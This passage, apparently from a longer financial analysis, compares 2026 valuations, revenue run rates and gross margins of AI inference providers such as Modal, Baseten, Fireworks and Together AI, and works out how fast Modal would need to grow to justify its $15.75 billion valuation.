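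That multiple is probably too high, because it compares an October price with July revenue. Fivefold growth in a year is about 14% a month. At that pace, the run rate would have reached $1.5 billion by October, and the proposed valuations would be 20 to 27 times that. Those multiples are still well above Modal's, even though Modal was growing faster.

Fireworks had disclosed a security breach on 9 October, less than two weeks before the report of the talks, but this apparently didn't stop investors from discussing a much higher valuation. An intruder used the company's internal credentials and may have obtained a small number of customers' access keys. Fireworks said the intruder hadn't reached models or data. The breach reflects worse on Fireworks than the July incident does on Modal, because the intruders in July came in through an application that a Modal customer had left open.

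Together AI raised $800 million at an $8.3 billion valuation earlier in 2026, and its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion by August, according to Activant Capital.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | October 2026 | $15.75 billion | over $1 billion | just under 16 | Bernhardsson |
| Baseten | January 2026 | $5 billion | $200 million (estimate for December 2025) | 25 | Baseten, Sacra |
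| Baseten | June 2026 | $11 billion and $13 billion | | | Verdict |
| Baseten | December 2026 | $26 billion and $30 billion | | | Faisal |
| Fireworks | July 2026 | $17.5 billion | over $1 billion | about 17 | Reuters, 东方财富网 |
| Fireworks (talks) | October 2026 | $30 billion to $40 billion | | | 智东西 |
| Together AI | 2026, by August | $8.3 billion | over $1 billion | about 8 | Activant Capital |

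Modal's multiple is close to that of Fireworks in July and about twice Together's. Sacra estimates gross margins of 50% for Fireworks and 45% for Together, so the difference between their multiples is hard to explain by margins. On those estimates, investors paid about 35 times gross profit for Fireworks and 18 times for Together. Modal would need a gross margin of 45% to be as cheap as Fireworks on this measure, but it had grown three times as fast as Fireworks over the previous year, which could justify a higher price.

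### Modal after the round

On 27 October the New York Stock Exchange named Bernhardsson as a guest on its program NYSE Live, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE Names Modal CEO for Live Discussion After $750 Million Round* (2026). Companies with no plans to list their shares can also appear on the program, so this isn't evidence of a coming listing.

EconoTimes also noted that Modal hadn't explained how it calculates its run rate, or whether the $300 million for sandboxes uses the same method as the revenue figure from May. If the methods differ, nobody can tell from these figures whether sandboxes grew more slowly than the rest of the business. By then Modal was also planning to run sandboxes on Nvidia's Vera CPU.

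In the last week of October Baseten released joey-1, an open model for making decisions, priced at one cent per million tokens (Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*). TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents for Jev. Modal has little revenue at stake, but a competitor was offering something similar to Jev for a quarter of the price only about six weeks after Jev went on the market.

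Cognition, a Modal customer, raised more than $3 billion at a $78 billion valuation on the day Baseten announced its round. It can now spend much more on Modal's GPUs and sandboxes, but it can also afford to rent machines directly and build its own system, as Amazon did.

### The case for a correction

Pär-Jörgen Pärson, a Swedish venture investor, warned in the autumn of 2026 that AI valuations in Sweden were heading for a substantial correction. He said comparable listed companies often trade at five to eight times revenue. Colliander compared that range with Modal's multiple of about 16, though Pärson's warning was not about Modal.

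If investors valued Modal at five to eight times its October run rate, it would be worth $5 billion to $8 billion, or 68% to 49% less than in October. At $5 billion, a share would cost about what the second group of investors paid in May.

A fall like that could begin with customers spending less. Uber used up its full-year budget for AI coding tools by April 2026 and then limited each engineer to $1,500 a month per tool. Activant calls such cuts marginal so far and expects cost-conscious companies to move work to cheaper open models. That would bring more business to Modal and its rivals, even if total spending on AI grew more slowly.

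Dependence on a few customers is another risk. The coding company Cursor once provided more than half of Fireworks's revenue, although Fireworks's chief executive, Lin Qiao, says the customer base is now more varied. Modal hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers.

### The case for paying more

Investors on the other side argue that the market is still young. Blackbird, an Australian venture firm and Baseten shareholder, wrote that adoption by large companies "hasn't truly begun" and that customers will rarely change inference providers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure startup Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn valuation* that Blackbird made its largest investment ever in Baseten's June round. The firm has therefore backed its view with money, but it also has a financial interest in promoting that view.

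There is good evidence that demand is growing. Activant estimates that inference now takes about two thirds of the computing power used for AI, up from one third in 2023.

The claim that customers will stay is weaker, and Baseten is an odd example of it because it advertises that customers own their models' weights and can take them elsewhere. Fireworks doesn't let customers export the models they fine-tune on its platform, which account for more than 95% of its token volume. Its customers are therefore harder to lose, unless they are willing to retrain their models. A Modal customer that runs its own model already has the weights.

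Investors sometimes pay high multiples for slower growth. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analyzing data, was valued at $134 billion around the start of 2026. That was about 25 times its annualized revenue of $5.4 billion, which was growing by more than 65% a year. But Databricks probably makes more profit on each dollar of revenue than a company that resells GPUs, because it sells mainly software.

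### How fast Modal would have to grow

If Modal is still worth $15.75 billion in October 2028, its run rate will have to be $2 billion for the valuation to be eight times run rate, which requires growth of 40% a year. A multiple of five requires a run rate of $3.2 billion, or growth of 77% a year. Listed companies' multiples are usually based on actual revenue, and by that measure Modal would have to grow by 56% to 112% a year to reach the same multiples.

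These figures assume that a dollar of Modal's revenue is as valuable as a dollar of the listed companies' revenue. If those companies are software firms with a gross margin of 75%, five to eight times revenue is 6.7 to 10.7 times gross profit. The run rate that Modal needs is then

```
run rate needed = $15.75 billion / (k × m)
```

Here k is the multiple of gross profit, between 6.7 and 10.7, and m is Modal's gross margin.

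| Modal's gross margin | Run rate needed in two years | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5.9 billion to $9.5 billion | 143% to 207% |
| 50% | $3.0 billion to $4.7 billion | 72% to 117% |
| 75% | $2.0 billion to $3.2 billion | 40% to 77% |

At its pace in the year before the round, Modal would reach even $9.5 billion in ten months. The people who call today's multiple a poor guide therefore have a point, since a company that looks expensive in October can look ordinary by spring if it doubles every three months.

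The table only shows what it takes for the valuation to stay the same, but investors who put in $750 million want a profit. If they expect a return of 25% a year, Modal has to be worth $24.6 billion after two years. With a 50% margin, its run rate would have to grow by 115% to 172% a year.

Growth on this scale also takes a lot of GPUs. At Modal's current list price, earning 70% of a $9.5 billion run rate from GPUs would require the equivalent of about 176,000 H100s in constant use. Securing them with upfront payments like those Srivastava described would take five to seven times what Modal raised in October. Modal could pay for some of this from revenue, but it would probably have to sell more shares, which would reduce the October investors' stake in the company.

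Modal's valuation depends as much on its margin as on its growth. To justify that valuation, Modal needs three times as much revenue at a 25% margin as at 75%, and competitors will have more chances to push the margin down as Modal grows. Activant expects independent companies to have a technical lead of 18 to 24 months, which could be gone by October 2028, although Activant is still optimistic about their long-term position.

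Many of Modal's customers, including Cognition, Lovable and Suno, are start-ups that pay some of their bills with investors' money. If investors became less willing to fund AI companies, these customers would have less to spend on GPUs and sandboxes, and Modal's growth could slow just as its valuation multiple fell.
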